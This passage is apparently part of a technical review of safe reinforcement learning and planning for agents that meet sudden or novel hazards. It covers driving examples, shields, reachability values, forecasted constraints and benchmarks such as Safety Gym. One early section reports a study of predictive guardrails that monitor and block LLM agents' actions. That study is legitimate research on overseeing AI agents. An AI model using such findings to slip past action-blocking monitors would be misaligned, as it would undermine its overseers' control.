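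Moving the computation into training lets the agent act quickly, but it can anticipate only what its training covered. A planner can use an obstacle's current position immediately, as long as its model includes that kind of obstacle.

### Predictive guardrails for language-model agents

Developers have begun to use similar predictions for language-model agents, which carry out tasks by choosing actions such as sending a file. A second model predicts the consequences of each proposed action, and the system either gives the agent the prediction as advice or blocks the action until the agent revises it. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared both uses with no prediction, for four language models. On office-style tasks, advice changed the safety score by between −3.4 and +2.6 points out of 100. Blocking raised it for all four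 models, by 3 to 10 points, but used about six times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes). On simulated household tasks, blocking increased the share of tasks completed safely for one model and reduced it for the other three. The predictions also tended to miss more risks beyond the next action. Some of the benefit didn't depend on foresight, because blocking and revising actions can make an agent safer simply by reducing how much it gets done. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the predictions for one model with irrelevant text, its safety score rose by another 3.5 points, while its task completion score fell by 10.5.

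## What makes a hazard new, and what fails when one appears

To look ahead, an agent needs to know where the hazards are, what counts as a hazard, and how the machine will respond to its controls. A hazard can be new in any of these respects, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

### Four kinds of novelty

Suppose the car trained on a clear, straight road where parked lorries were the only obstacles. Four changes could catch it out in use:

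| What is new | Example | What fails | What still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| The position of a familiar obstacle | A lorry parked just beyond a bend | Sensing, because the position arrives too late | Policy, model and filter, once the lorry is visible |
| The kind of hazard | A pedestrian on the road | The learned parts, such as the policy and the safety critic | A filter that avoids anything solid, if the sensors detect it |
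| The rule | A lane that the authorities close after training | The cost signal and limit that shaped the policy | Sensors and model; a filter can enforce the rule once somebody supplies it |
| The machine's response | A heavy load that cuts full braking from 5 to 3 m/s² | The model behind every predicted stopping distance | Detection of the lorry |

A car can round a bend and meet a lorry even if everything it has learned is correct, and retraining cannot let it see round the bend. With a heavy load or on a wet road, the car needs 16.7 m to stop from 10 m/s instead of the predicted 10 m. Real events often combine several of these hazards. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a lorry may be both hidden and of a kind that was absent from training.

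### How fast the car can go for a given view

The car can stop for a stationary obstacle if its stopping distance, v²/(2a), is no longer than the distance R at which the obstacle comes into view. Solving for the speed gives:

v ≤ √(2aR)

With brakes of 5 m/s², the limit is 10 m/s for a view of 10 m and about 7 m/s for a view of 5 m. Seeing twice as far raises it by only 41%. A heavy load lowers the limit, and so does an obstacle that may be moving towards the car:

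| Distance at which the obstacle comes into view | Normal brakes | Heavy load (3 m/s²) | Normal brakes, obstacle approaching at 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 7.1 m/s | 5.5 m/s | 2.1 m/s |
| 10 m | 10 m/s | 7.7 m/s | 5 m/s |
| 20 m | 14.1 m/s | 11.0 m/s | 9.1 m/s |
| 40 m | 20 m/s | 15.5 m/s | 15 m/s |

The last column uses Fraichard's formula, which includes the room to reverse away. All these figures assume an instant reaction. If the lorry comes into view just after a decision, the car travels on for up to 0.1 s before reacting, which lowers the first two limits for normal brakes to 6.6 and 9.5 m/s.

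R is the length of road visible to the sensor, which can be much shorter than the sensor's rated range. A laser scanner that reaches 200 m gives a view of only 10 m if a wall hides the road beyond. An agent trained by reward will slow down for such a wall only if hidden obstacles were common enough in training for slowing down to increase its reward. A planner that treats unseen road as clear won't slow down at all. The simplest remedy is to assume that a lorry is parked where the visible road ends. The stopping-distance barrier then becomes R − v²/10, and keeping it positive limits the agent to speeds from which it can stop within R.

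### Safety values for unfamiliar surroundings

A reachability value depends on the layout of the obstacles, so a robot that discovers a new obstacle needs a new value. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Derajić (2026) notes that computing a new value for each observed layout takes too long during a run. Derajić instead trains neural networks in advance on solved examples. At run time, a network takes the robot's current observation, or its list of detected obstacles, and outputs a safety function for that layout fast enough for the controller to use.

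Derajić limits the damage a network's mistakes can do. The reachability value is the worst margin from now on, so it equals the present margin minus a correction that is never negative. The robot calculates the present margin directly, and the network learns only the correction. For the car, the present margin is the distance D to the lorry and the right correction is v²/10. The predicted safe set never includes the inside of an obstacle that the system has represented, however wrong the network's correction is.

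This guarantee is much narrower than a guarantee against collisions. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s and the network outputs a correction of 4 m instead of 10 m. The system then rates the car as safe until it is 4 m from the lorry, which is much too close to stop in time. The margin also doesn't account for obstacles that the sensors miss.

Derajić used the learned values as an end condition for a planner, as Wang and colleagues did, and as a barrier in a safety filter. Both methods have versions for stationary and moving obstacles. One filter combines a separate barrier for each moving obstacle, so the number of obstacles can vary. These methods avoided collisions better than geometric and hand-designed alternatives in simulations and in hardware experiments on ground and flying robots. The advantage was clearest with moving obstacles and short planning horizons.

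The first four methods in the dissertation work only for simple robot models, because the solver that produces their training examples divides all possible states into a grid. A fifth method replaces the solver with a search over extreme control inputs, such as full braking or full steering. For a broad class of machines, an extreme input is always among the safest, so the search can skip intermediate inputs. This extended the approach to systems with up to 13 state variables.

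### A pedestrian the agent had never met

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, tested a hazard that was missing from an agent's earlier training. In CARLA, a driving simulator, a truck stands at the roadside, and a pedestrian steps out from in front of it into the car's path. The truck hides the pedestrian until there is little time to react. Their system, SAGE, works as follows:

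1. Several neural networks predict the next state and the probability of a safety violation. SAGE combines this probability with the networks' uncertainty into a number called fear.
2. It compares the previous prediction with what actually happened. The size of the error is called curiosity, and a large error lowers the level of fear that the system tolerates.
3. If fear exceeds that level, an expert policy takes control for a short time.
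4. The agent later learns to imitate the expert, most strongly where it estimates that the expert's action was much better than its own.

The expert in this test had learned from human driving and human corrections. A standard agent without an expert hit the pedestrian in its first encounters and was still colliding after extended training. SAGE's reward rose more steadily, and later in training SAGE kept a longer time to collision and varied its acceleration less than the standard agent.

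The pedestrian was new only at the start, since both agents then trained on the same scene repeatedly, and SAGE's expert could already handle it. The test therefore measures how well an agent learns about a new hazard with help, not whether it would survive the first encounter alone. The agent also couldn't recognise a pedestrian as such, because it received only the distance to the nearest object in each of 36 directions, its own speed and the position of its goal. The new hazard it faced was therefore a solid object appearing at close range. The agent could respond only every 0.5 s, and a car at 10 m/s travels 5 m in that time.

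A second experiment by Hu and colleagues gives firmer numbers. They changed the paths of other vehicles in recorded traffic scenes from Waymo, a self-driving car company, to create dangerous encounters such as sudden cut-ins. On 100 altered scenes held out for testing, SAGE collided in 13.2%, compared with 43.8% for a standard agent and 29.0% for an earlier fear-based method. SAGE had not trained on these scenes, but it had trained on the same sort of encounter.

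They also tested a small wheeled robot as another vehicle repeatedly crossed its path. When the vehicle cut in, the expert typically stopped abruptly. Over nine rounds of use and further training, the robot learned to pass behind the vehicle instead. Experience can thus replace an abrupt correction with a smoother one if the hazard comes back and the first encounters do no harm.

### A rule added after training

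A trained policy has no information about a rule that somebody introduces later, but a planner can apply the rule from outside. Huang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *ASAP*, did this for a generative planner, which learns from recorded demonstrations rather than from reward and turns random noise into a complete path. ASAP adds new constraints without retraining:

1. The network proposes a change to the whole path, in one large step or several smaller ones.
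2. For each point on the path, ASAP calculates the signed distance to the forbidden region, which is positive outside and negative inside.
3. If the distance is below a threshold, ASAP moves the point by the shortest route that reaches the threshold. The threshold starts below zero and rises to zero at the last step.

If a point is still 0.3 m inside a new obstacle at the last step, ASAP moves it 0.3 m to the nearest edge. Signed distance rises by 1 m for every metre moved along the shortest way out, so the correction is exact however large it is. The guarantee therefore holds even when the planner generates the path in a single step. Earlier planners with such guarantees needed many small corrections, which made them slow.

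The table compares the planner with and without ASAP. Zero means that the plan met every constraint, and the last column covers rival methods that also achieved zero:

| Task | Constraint added after training | Violation without ASAP | Violation with ASAP | Planning time with ASAP | Planning time of rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Two new obstacles | 0.42 | 0 | 0.06 s | 2.3–36 s |
| One-legged robot | A limit on torso height | 0.01 | 0 | 0.05 s | 1.0–1.7 s |
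| Arm stacking blocks | Joint ranges 10% narrower | 0.30 | 0 | 0.10 s | 37–69 s |
| Real arm handing over an ice cream | A juicer in the way | 0.35 | 0 | 0.04 s | 13.2 s |

In the three simulated tasks, the corrected planner scored at least as well as the uncorrected one. When Huang and colleagues narrowed the joint ranges by 30%, the arm still obeyed the limits, but its score fell because the narrower ranges excluded some of the motions it needed.

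The speed matters if a constraint appears during a run, because a car at 10 m/s travels 132 m in 13.2 s but only 0.4 m in 0.04 s. In the handover test, though, Huang and colleagues supplied the juicer's shape as an enlarged ellipsoid, so the robot didn't have to discover it. They also removed the real juicer from runs in which the robot might have hit it, and checked for collisions by calculation.

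The guarantee covers the points of the plan, but not the machine's ability to follow it. ASAP can move a point as far as necessary, even if the machine can't reach it in time. If a car travelling at 10 m/s is 5 m from a lorry, ASAP could produce a plan in which every future point is short of the lorry, but the car would still crash because it couldn't brake hard enough.

### The same hazard after a change of body or task

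Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, studied what happens to a learned constraint when the hazard stays the same and something else changes. They built three simulated environments:

- A two-legged running robot has to stay below 3.2 m/s. Every million steps it loses its front or back leg, or gets it back.
- A four-legged robot has to stay below 2.6 m/s, and loses its two front legs or its two back legs in the same way.
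- A robot arm turns off a tap, pushes a button and closes a drawer, then goes through the three tasks again. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its goal, and the cost is the angle in degrees at which the mug tilts.

Violations under CPO jumped when the arm switched from the tap task to the button task, and again when the button task returned, although the mug and the cost of tipping it never changed. CPO predicts cost from the states its current policy visits, and a new task sends the arm along new paths. Coursey and colleagues conclude that the agent forgets the constraint when the reward changes. In *Hazard Compression*, by contrast, the agent forgot hazards because its multiplier had made them rare.

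The method that avoided the jump, Safe EWC, builds on elastic weight consolidation, a standard defence against forgetting. After each task, it estimates how much each weight in the policy network matters for the actions the policy chooses. During later tasks, it penalises changes to the important weights. Safe EWC also subtracts 5 points of reward for each unit of cost. The averages over five training runs were:

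| Method | Two-legged robot | Four-legged robot | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | return 2,079, cost 7,368 | return 3,282, cost 9,181 | success 89%, cost 112,210 |
| CPO | return 1,536, cost 496 | return 2,709, cost 886 | success 85%, cost 68,818 |
| Ordinary multiplier | return 1,554, cost 831 | return 2,676, cost 1,010 | success 12%, cost 55,758 |
| PID multiplier | return 1,488, cost 577 | return 2,689, cost 801 | success 1%, cost 18,057 |
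| Safe EWC | return 1,631, cost 393 | return 2,690, cost 312 | success 14%, cost 25,014 |

Safe EWC's lower cost on the arm came with a success rate of 14%, compared with 85% for CPO. An arm that rarely reaches the button also has fewer chances to knock over the mug. The PID multiplier had the lowest cost and almost never completed a task, so a low cost here is poor evidence that the agent remembers the constraint. The results on the four-legged robot are better evidence, because Safe EWC had less than half the cost of any other method there, with nearly the same return as the other constrained methods.

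The running tasks are lenient in that their only rule is a speed limit, and a robot that has just lost a leg is more likely to run too slowly than too fast. For the car, by contrast, the change to a heavy load itself creates the danger.

Coursey and colleagues also tried giving weights less protection from change if they had contributed to costly behaviour, so that the agent could unlearn that behaviour. This barely reduced the cost on the two-legged robot, from 6,423 to 6,294. They suggest that future methods should preserve the constraints themselves. Their set-up assumes that the agent knows when the task changes and is allowed to break the limit while it relearns, but neither would be true for an agent controlling a car that a driver has just loaded with bricks.

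### Inferring the change during a run

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, let the agent work out the change for itself, without retraining. The hidden parameters are quantities such as mass and friction, which affect the robot's motion but which it can't observe. Before use, they train a set of networks g₁ to g_k that together describe many possible kinds of motion. At run time, the prediction for a state s and an action a is:

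next state = b₁g₁(s, a) + b₂g₂(s, a) + … + b_k g_k(s, a)

The agent fits the coefficients b to its recent movements, which is a quick calculation. Both the policy and the shield then use these coefficients.

Suppose a heavy load reduces the car's deceleration to 60% of normal at every brake setting. For 0.1 s, the car brakes at the setting that normally gives 1 m/s², and it slows by 0.06 m/s instead of 0.1 m/s. It can then calculate that full braking now gives 3 m/s² and that stopping from 10 m/s takes 16.7 m.

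The shield allows for remaining errors:

1. If the robot is too far from any hazard for one step to cause a violation, it carries out the policy's action.
2. Otherwise, the shield draws several actions from the policy and predicts the next state for each.
3. It subtracts a margin for prediction error from each predicted safety distance.
4. It picks at random from the best actions that still have a positive score. If there are none, it picks the action with the highest score.

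The margin comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to bound the next one. In its basic form, with 99 recent errors and a tolerated failure rate of 2%, the bound is the 98th smallest error. Kwon and colleagues proved that the average rate of violations is at most

δ + ε(1 − δ)

where δ is the rate at which the true error exceeds the bound and ε accounts for steps on which the shield doesn't find a safe action. With δ = 2% and ε = 0, up to 20 steps in a run of 1,000 may still be violations. If ε is 5%, the figure rises to 69. They acknowledge that guaranteeing ε = 0 would require complete knowledge of the dynamics.

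Kwon and colleagues tested the method with two simulated robots on four tasks each. In training, gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction varied between 0.3 and 1.7. In the test, the values lay outside that range, from 0.15 to 0.3 or from 1.7 to 2.5, and there were more obstacles. They gave the true parameters to the competing methods but not to their own. Even so, their method, which also discourages risky actions during training, combined high returns with low violation rates. CPO also had a low violation rate, but its returns were lower. The shield added between 5% and 45% to the running time.

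The shield usually predicts only one or two steps ahead, because prediction errors build up over longer horizons. For a car, inferring that the brakes are weak therefore helps only if the shield also calculates a stopping distance.

The agent also has to use its brakes to learn anything about them. The stopping-distance barrier with α = 1 starts to brake gently 20 m from the lorry, and with a heavy load even gentle braking reveals the weakness before the car reaches the 16.7 m mark. If a filter lets the car coast to 10 m, braking reveals the weakness too late. On a wet road, early braking may not help, because gentle braking works normally and only hard braking reveals that the tyres can't deliver more than 3 m/s².

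Kwon and colleagues themselves warn of "false confidence" in such guarantees when the changes violate the method's assumptions or when its training data cover extreme conditions poorly. They recommend using the shield as one of several layers of protection.

### Constraints set from a forecast

Adaptive shielding responds to a change that has already begun. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, tries to set the constraints in advance. Each run has a context, which covers things like the density of traffic, the aggressiveness of other drivers and the noise in the sensors. The context stays fixed within a run and changes between runs. The method has four steps:

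1. A network infers the current context from the first few movements of the run.
2. A second network forecasts the contexts of later runs, with a region of uncertainty around each forecast.
3. A third network predicts a pessimistic value for the car's future clearance, which is its distance from other vehicles minus a safe gap that grows with speed.
4. A filter simulates many action sequences and keeps those with enough clearance in the worst context in the region of uncertainty. If it finds none, the car falls back on a cautious action, such as braking in its lane.

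Tomashevskiy tested the method on a simulated motorway merge. In one comparison, the context had a 30% chance of changing after each run, and the method gained one component at a time:

| Version | Collision rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 17.52% | 10.47 |
| Fixed constraint | 6.72% | 9.89 |
| Constraint based on the current context | 2.74% | 10.91 |
| Forecast added | 2.03% | 10.51 |
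| Calibrated uncertainty added (full method) | 0.21% | 11.73 |

The forecast lowered the collision rate by only 0.7 percentage points, while the calibrated region of uncertainty removed about 90% of the remaining collisions. Preparing for the worst plausible context thus helped far more than predicting the most likely one. Part of the reason may be that the filter's formula checks the car's tenth future step against the context forecast for the tenth future run, although the context can't change within a run. The forecast then works mainly as an extra safety margin.

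The method also reduced collisions on three road layouts that Tomashevskiy had kept out of the main tests. The rate fell from 6.18% to 0.49% at an intersection and from 7.94% to 0.35% on a racetrack. For the third layout, a motorway, the summary gives 11.76% and 0.34%, but these are exactly the averages of the detailed results for the merge. The summary has probably swapped the figures for the merge and the motorway, in which case the motorway rate fell from 14.76% to 1.88%.

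Tomashevskiy assumes that contexts follow a pattern, so past runs help predict the next. The harder tests on the merge went beyond the training conditions in how often the context changed. A forecaster of this kind could learn that heavy traffic tends to follow light traffic, but it has no basis for predicting a context that has never occurred.

### Limits based on how fast the agent can adapt

Even a correct forecast is of little use if the agent can't adapt in time. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, therefore compares the size of the predicted change with the largest change from which the agent can reliably recover. The estimate of this capacity comes from training, where the method records the size of each change after which violations returned to a tolerable level within a set time. The ratio of the two is:

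ρ = predicted change / capacity

If ρ is above 1, the method lowers the maximum risk it allows for each action from τ₀ to τ₀ − k(ρ − 1), where k is a constant. Suppose the capacity is 0.4, the predicted change is 0.6 and the normal risk limit τ₀ is 0.30. Then ρ is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and with k = 0.2 the limit falls to 0.20. A shield replaces any action whose risk is above the new limit. The agent can also receive a penalty for risky actions while ρ is above 1, so it learns to avoid them.

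In a simulated merge with ten training runs per method, the approach mainly reduced violations shortly after a change of context. The context had a 50% chance of changing at every step, so it lasted two steps on average, which leaves a forecaster little to predict. A more serious problem is that the capacity estimate comes from changes the agent has already survived. A network that has never encountered ice may place it close to a wet road on its internal scale, which would keep ρ below 1.

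*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) combines both ideas with a budget for harm in a system called LILAC+. The system limits the harm allowed at each step to the remaining budget divided by the number of steps left, and lowers this limit when the predicted risk is high or ρ exceeds 1. With 25 units left for 1,000 steps, the limit is 0.025 units per step in calm conditions and lower in dangerous ones. An action must also satisfy the limits set by the context and the adaptation speed.

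Under strong changes in traffic and sensor noise, an unconstrained agent had 165.10 violations, an agent with fixed constraints had 4.76 and LILAC+ had 1.55. Their rewards were 177.56, 119.48 and 109.70. Fixed constraints removed 97% of the violations. LILAC+ removed about two thirds of the rest but earned 8% less reward than the agent with fixed constraints. LILAC+ read the current context directly from the simulator, which a real car cannot do. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the constraints may be wrong when the predictor cannot represent a change, especially an abrupt one.

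### Hazards that neither sensors nor data represent

Every method in this section has the same limitation. ASAP needs the obstacle's shape, Derajić's guarantee covers only represented obstacles, and the forecasters depend on the future resembling the past. Better sensors and more data can't fully solve this problem.

Two streets with a parked van can look identical to a self-driving car, even if a child is hidden behind the van in only one of them. Until the child appears, the car receives the same observations in both streets, so it has to follow the same policy in both. If it drives slowly enough to stop for the child, it also drives slowly past the van in the empty street, and if it drives fast, it hits the child. With more data, the designer can estimate how often such vans hide children, which helps to set a limit on the probability of a collision, but the car still can't distinguish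 the two streets before the child appears.

One reply is that the car can plan for the worst case, using limits on how close a hidden obstacle could be and how fast it could move, without identifying what is behind the van. If the visible distance is 5 m and a hidden obstacle would be stationary when it appears, slowing from 10 to 7 m/s is enough. This adds about 0.8 s over a 20 m stretch, not counting the time to slow down and speed up again. The collision rates in Tomashevskiy's component test also support planning for the worst case.

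It is hard to decide how extreme a case to plan for. If the obstacle might be approaching at 5 m/s, the speed limit for a 5 m view falls to 2.1 m/s, and if it might be approaching at 8 m/s, no forward speed is safe. A worst-case guarantee therefore depends on a judgement about which cases are too unlikely to include, and it no longer holds if a hazard outside the included cases appears.

Caution under uncertainty is less demanding. The agent drives normally in familiar conditions and slows down, or widens its margins, when its predictions become unreliable. This works if the hazard makes the observations look unusual, but a street with a child behind a van may look ordinary. Measures based on past errors also respond late. In the basic conformal method with 99 stored errors, the bound is the second-largest error, so it doesn't grow until the car has made two unusually large errors.

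The measure of uncertainty can itself be unsuitable. SAGE averages the spread that each of its networks predicts for the next state. This spread reflects how noisy the outcomes were in training, and it need not increase for an unfamiliar input. Disagreement between the networks, which Ju and colleagues used in their safety filter, is usually a better sign of missing data, although networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong answer. Hu and colleagues concede that fear may be poorly calibrated when sensors fail or the situation is highly unusual, which can make the expert take over too late or unnecessarily.

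The remaining option is to hand over control, which works only if whoever takes over can deal with the hazard. In one of Hu and colleagues' tests, the agent switched to a new route after 1,000 runs. Fear and takeovers increased immediately, and the agent lost less performance than its competitors. But the expert that took over was a policy already trained on the new route, and no such expert exists if the hazard is new to everyone.

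A human driver may understand a situation that no policy has encountered, but needs time to respond. If that takes 2 s, a car at 10 m/s travels 20 m before it starts to brake, so the system must alert the driver at least 30 m from the lorry to leave 10 m for braking. If an obstacle first appears 10 m ahead, only an automatic response is fast enough. The car can brake fully without first identifying the obstacle, though stopping can itself be dangerous on a motorway or a level crossing.

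## Motion-planning and navigation benchmarks

Much of the evidence on safe reinforcement learning comes from a few families of simulated tasks. How relevant a result is to suddenly appearing hazards depends on how the hazards in the task behave and when the agent can detect them.

### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

OpenAI released Safety Gym in November 2019. In each run, one of three robots moves on a flat square floor. Point turns and drives, Car has two driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs. The robot has to reach a goal area, press the right button or push a box into a goal area. Ray and colleagues built each combination of robot and task at three levels, with no hazards at level 0, some at level 1 and many at level 2.

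Safety Gym has five kinds of hazard: circular zones that the robot can drive through but should avoid, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons, and small moving objects called gremlins. By default, every unsafe step has the same cost, no matter how many hazards the robot touches or how hard it hits them. Safety Gym doesn't set a cost limit, so researchers choose their own, usually 25.

The successor, Safety-Gymnasium, keeps these tasks. In Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* task, the robot earns reward for moving closer to the goal and a bonus for reaching it. A new goal then appears elsewhere, and the hazards stay where they are. The robot detects objects with simulated lidar, a distance sensor that covers 16 directions and has a range of 3 units. The table compares this task with Safety-Gymnasium's *Button* task:

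| Task and level | Stationary hazards | Moving hazards | Hazards within range at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, level 1 | 8 zones | None | 97% |
| Goal, level 2 | 10 zones, 10 vases | None | 80% |
| Button, level 1 | 4 zones, 3 wrong buttons | 4 gremlins | 97% |
| Button, level 2 | 8 zones, 3 wrong buttons | 6 gremlins | 88% |

The figures in the last column are calculated as if all positions were independent and uniform over the square. The true figures differ slightly because the simulator keeps objects a small distance apart.

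The robot detects most hazards from the first step and the rest once they are within 3 units, which is ten times the radius of a hazard zone. The default lidar goes through a list of objects and checks which are in range, so it detects a gremlin in range even if a pillar is in the way.

Among Safety Gym's obstacles, only gremlins move by themselves. Under the default settings in *engine.py*, each gremlin travels round a circle with a radius of 0.3 units. A robot can avoid it by treating the whole circle as a solid obstacle, without predicting the gremlin's position.

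Ray and colleagues rearranged the layout at the start of every run so that agents couldn't memorise a route. They didn't reserve any layouts for testing, although they point out that their software allows it. The hazards in a test therefore differ from those in training only in position.

Testing a new kind of hazard would require both adding the object and giving the agent a way to sense it. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Objects* documentation, each lidar detects only its own class of object. An agent trained with lidars for goals, zones and vases has no sensor that responds to a pillar. The designer could assign the pillar to the vase lidar, but it would then look like a vase to the agent.

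### Hazards that chase and hazards out of view

*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) extends Safety Gym with more robots, including a drone and two robot arms, and with hazards that float in three dimensions. It also adds tasks in which the robot chases moving targets or keeps them out of a protected area. The most relevant addition is the ghost, a hazard that moves slowly towards the robot, so learning to stay out of a fixed circle is not enough to avoid it.

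Zhao and colleagues set the target cost to zero for every constrained algorithm and found that CPO, PCPO and multiplier methods had difficulty reaching it. Replacing eight stationary hazard zones with eight moving ones, called ghosts, raised the cost of an unconstrained agent on every robot. However, they report that most of the constrained algorithms became safer on the Point robot after this change.

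That conclusion depends on the score, which is an algorithm's cost divided by the unconstrained agent's cost. Suppose the unconstrained agent's cost rises from 10 to 30 and a constrained agent's from 2 to 3. The score improves from 0.2 to 0.1, although the constrained agent now has 50% more unsafe contact. The result shows that the constraints prevented a larger share of the harm, but total harm may still have risen. The ghosts also weren't new to the algorithms, which had trained with them.

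In *HASARD*, Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) object that the hazards in Safety-Gymnasium either stand still or follow set paths. Their benchmark uses the Doom video game engine. The agent sees only a 90-degree camera view of its surroundings, and a run lasts up to 2,100 steps, or one minute of game time. In one of the six tasks, the agent has to detonate barrels without hurting bystanders who wander past. In another, it climbs down a cave, and longer falls count more toward the safety limit.

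Higher levels introduce new features. In one task, the agent jumps between platforms above lava. The platforms are fixed on level 1, change layout at set intervals on level 2, and also sway on level 3. A weapon-collecting task adds acid pits on level 3. Some versions have a hard constraint, in which any violation has immediate consequences.

In HASARD, hazards can come into view late and the surroundings change during a run. A researcher could also train an agent on level 1 and test it on level 3, where some hazards would be of a new kind. Tomilin and colleagues instead trained the agent on each level in turn, as a curriculum. They acknowledge that the physics is inaccurate, which makes the benchmark a poor guide to how hard a real machine would have to brake.

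### Classical planners and a learned policy among sprinklers

*Real-Time Motion Planning with Dynamic Hazards* (Iceland, Tuisov and colleagues, 2026) compared classical planners with reinforcement learning on identical scenes. A point-sized robot crosses a field 100 units long and 50 units wide. At each step it moves exactly 1 unit, so it cannot stop, and it can turn by up to 45 degrees. Each rotating sprinkler wets a wedge of ground reaching 10 to 20 units from its centre. The robot succeeds if it reaches the goal dry within 400 steps.

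The sprinklers turn either at a constant 10 degrees per second or at a speed that drifts randomly between 5 and 15. The robot detects either the whole field or only what lies within 20 units. For each of the four combinations, Iceland and colleagues ran every method on the same 1,000 scenes.

When sprinklers move at constant speeds, the planner can compute where every visible one will be at any future moment. It can then use A*, a standard search algorithm, to look for the shortest dry route through space and time. If the view is limited, the planner uses the sprinklers detected so far and replans when a new one blocks the route. When speeds are random, future positions are uncertain, so the planner is UCT, which samples many possible futures and searches them for a fixed time before each decision.

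The learned policy is a neural network that receives two images centred on the robot and picks a turn. It had no cost limit. In training it earned 25 points for reaching the goal and lost 2 for getting wet, which also ended the run.

| Sprinkler speed and view | Method | Success | Steps to the goal | Longest decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, full view | A* | 100% | 114 | 39 s, before the start |
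| | Learned policy | 85.3% | 135 | 0.003 s |
| Constant, limited view | A* | 96.4% | 117 | 5.7 s |
| | Learned policy | 81.3% | 136 | 0.003 s |
| Random, full view | UCT, 0.1 s per decision | 52.1% | 183 | 0.1 s |
| | UCT, 1 s per decision | 75.6% | 199 | 1 s |
| | Learned policy | 76.3% | 152 | 0.003 s |
| Random, limited view | UCT, 0.1 s per decision | 53.4% | 179 | 0.1 s |
| | UCT, 1 s per decision | 74.8% | 200 | 1 s |
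| | Learned policy | 75.9% | 150 | 0.003 s |

When the sprinklers were predictable, A* was clearly better if the robot could wait several seconds for a plan. When they were random, the learned policy took paths about a quarter shorter than the slowest version of UCT and decided several hundred times faster. Its success rate was about one percentage point higher than that version's, which could easily be chance in 1,000 runs. UCT succeeded in 14% of runs when limited to 0.01 s per decision.

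UCT's results also depended on how far ahead it searched. In the main tests it chose a new action only every five steps, so the same number of choices covered a longer time. When it chose at every step, with the same 1 s of computing time, its success rate fell from 75.6% to 15.6%. Varying the learned policy's discount factor between 0.95 and 0.999 had no noticeable effect.

Iceland and colleagues conclude that unpredictable motion matters more than a limited view in deciding which approach works. This is right for the scenes they tested, since limiting the view lowered the scores of A* and the learned policy by at most 4 percentage points. But the robot can turn round completely in four steps, so even the limited view of 20 units is several times the distance it needs to avoid a stationary obstacle. The experiment didn't test a view close to that minimum distance, where the length of the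 view should matter most.

Iceland and colleagues also acknowledge that the test scenes came from the same family as the training scenes. The policy had trained with similar sprinklers, so the results don't indicate how it would handle another kind of hazard. The decision times exclude training, which took about 100 hours for each policy that faced random speeds, estimated from the reported number of steps and simulation speed. UCT is only one way to plan under uncertainty, and Iceland and colleagues note that others could give different results.

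### A learned policy that gives the planner a starting point

A planner and a learned policy can also work together. To save time, model predictive control often improves an existing plan, usually its own previous one, instead of comparing all possible plans. If that plan keeps the car behind a slow lorry, the planner may refine the braking without evaluating a move into the free lane.

Fischer, Steiner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)*, used constrained reinforcement learning to supply a different starting plan. The paper went online in December 2025, but it comes from a 2023 conference. The method works as follows:

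1. Train a driving policy with a safety index that rises as the gap to another vehicle shrinks and as the car closes in faster. The policy incurs a cost when the index is too high and does not fall quickly enough.
2. Weight this cost with a Lagrange multiplier that depends on the state, so the price is higher in dangerous situations.
3. During driving, simulate the trained policy over the planning horizon to get a complete manoeuvre.
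4. Let the planner improve this manoeuvre, carry out the first action and start again from step 3.

The planner doesn't have to follow the policy's manoeuvre. It uses it only to decide which part of the space of plans to search.

Fischer and colleagues tested the method on a simulated three-lane motorway, with 1,000 runs per method and traffic density. A run ended early if the car crashed or left the road:

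| Traffic | Method | Runs with a crash or road exit | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Learned policy alone | 30.8% | 23.1 m/s |
| | Planner alone | 62.5% | 24.4 m/s |
| | Combination | 21.5% | 24.6 m/s |
| Dense | Learned policy alone | 54.0% | 22.5 m/s |
| | Planner alone | 78.8% | 24.8 m/s |
| | Combination | 35.3% | 24.5 m/s |

The planner and learned policy together failed less often than either alone and drove faster than the learned policy. This supports the idea that a learned starting point helps a planner get out of a poor plan. The failure rates are still extremely high for driving, and the planner is a weak baseline because it fails in most runs. Failures are possible partly because the planner may relax its collision constraints, at a penalty, when it can't satisfy them.

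The test contained no sudden hazards of the kind that cause late braking. Other vehicles never changed lanes, so none could cut in. Fischer and colleagues didn't measure computing time because their simulator was slow at predicting the policy's manoeuvre. They suggest a smaller network and a faster simulator for real-time use.

### The case for doing without reinforcement learning

Join and Fliess (2025) argue in *Avoidance of an unexpected obstacle without reinforcement learning* that control theory can handle unexpected obstacles without training. They cite the computer scientist Yann LeCun's complaint that reinforcement learning needs "ridiculously large numbers of trials" for each new task.

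Join and Fliess tested two controllers on a simulated vehicle that follows a path fixed in advance. If an obstacle appears on the path, the vehicle adds a safety margin around it, goes round on the side with the shorter detour, and rejoins the path. One controller uses a model of the vehicle and continually estimates the difference between the model and the actual motion. The other replaces the model with a very simple equation and keeps re-estimating the equation's unknown part from recent measurements.

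Both controllers avoided the obstacles in the runs shown, even with noisy measurements. They also did so under a disturbance that randomly changed the vehicle's sideways motion by up to 50%, as a strong crosswind might. The controller without a model always passed on the right because its steering was restricted, and it came fairly close to the obstacle.

Join and Fliess reported no success rates for these demonstrations and ran no reinforcement learning method for comparison. The problem is also easy because the vehicle's controls set its speed and direction directly, which lets it stop or turn at once, unlike the example car.

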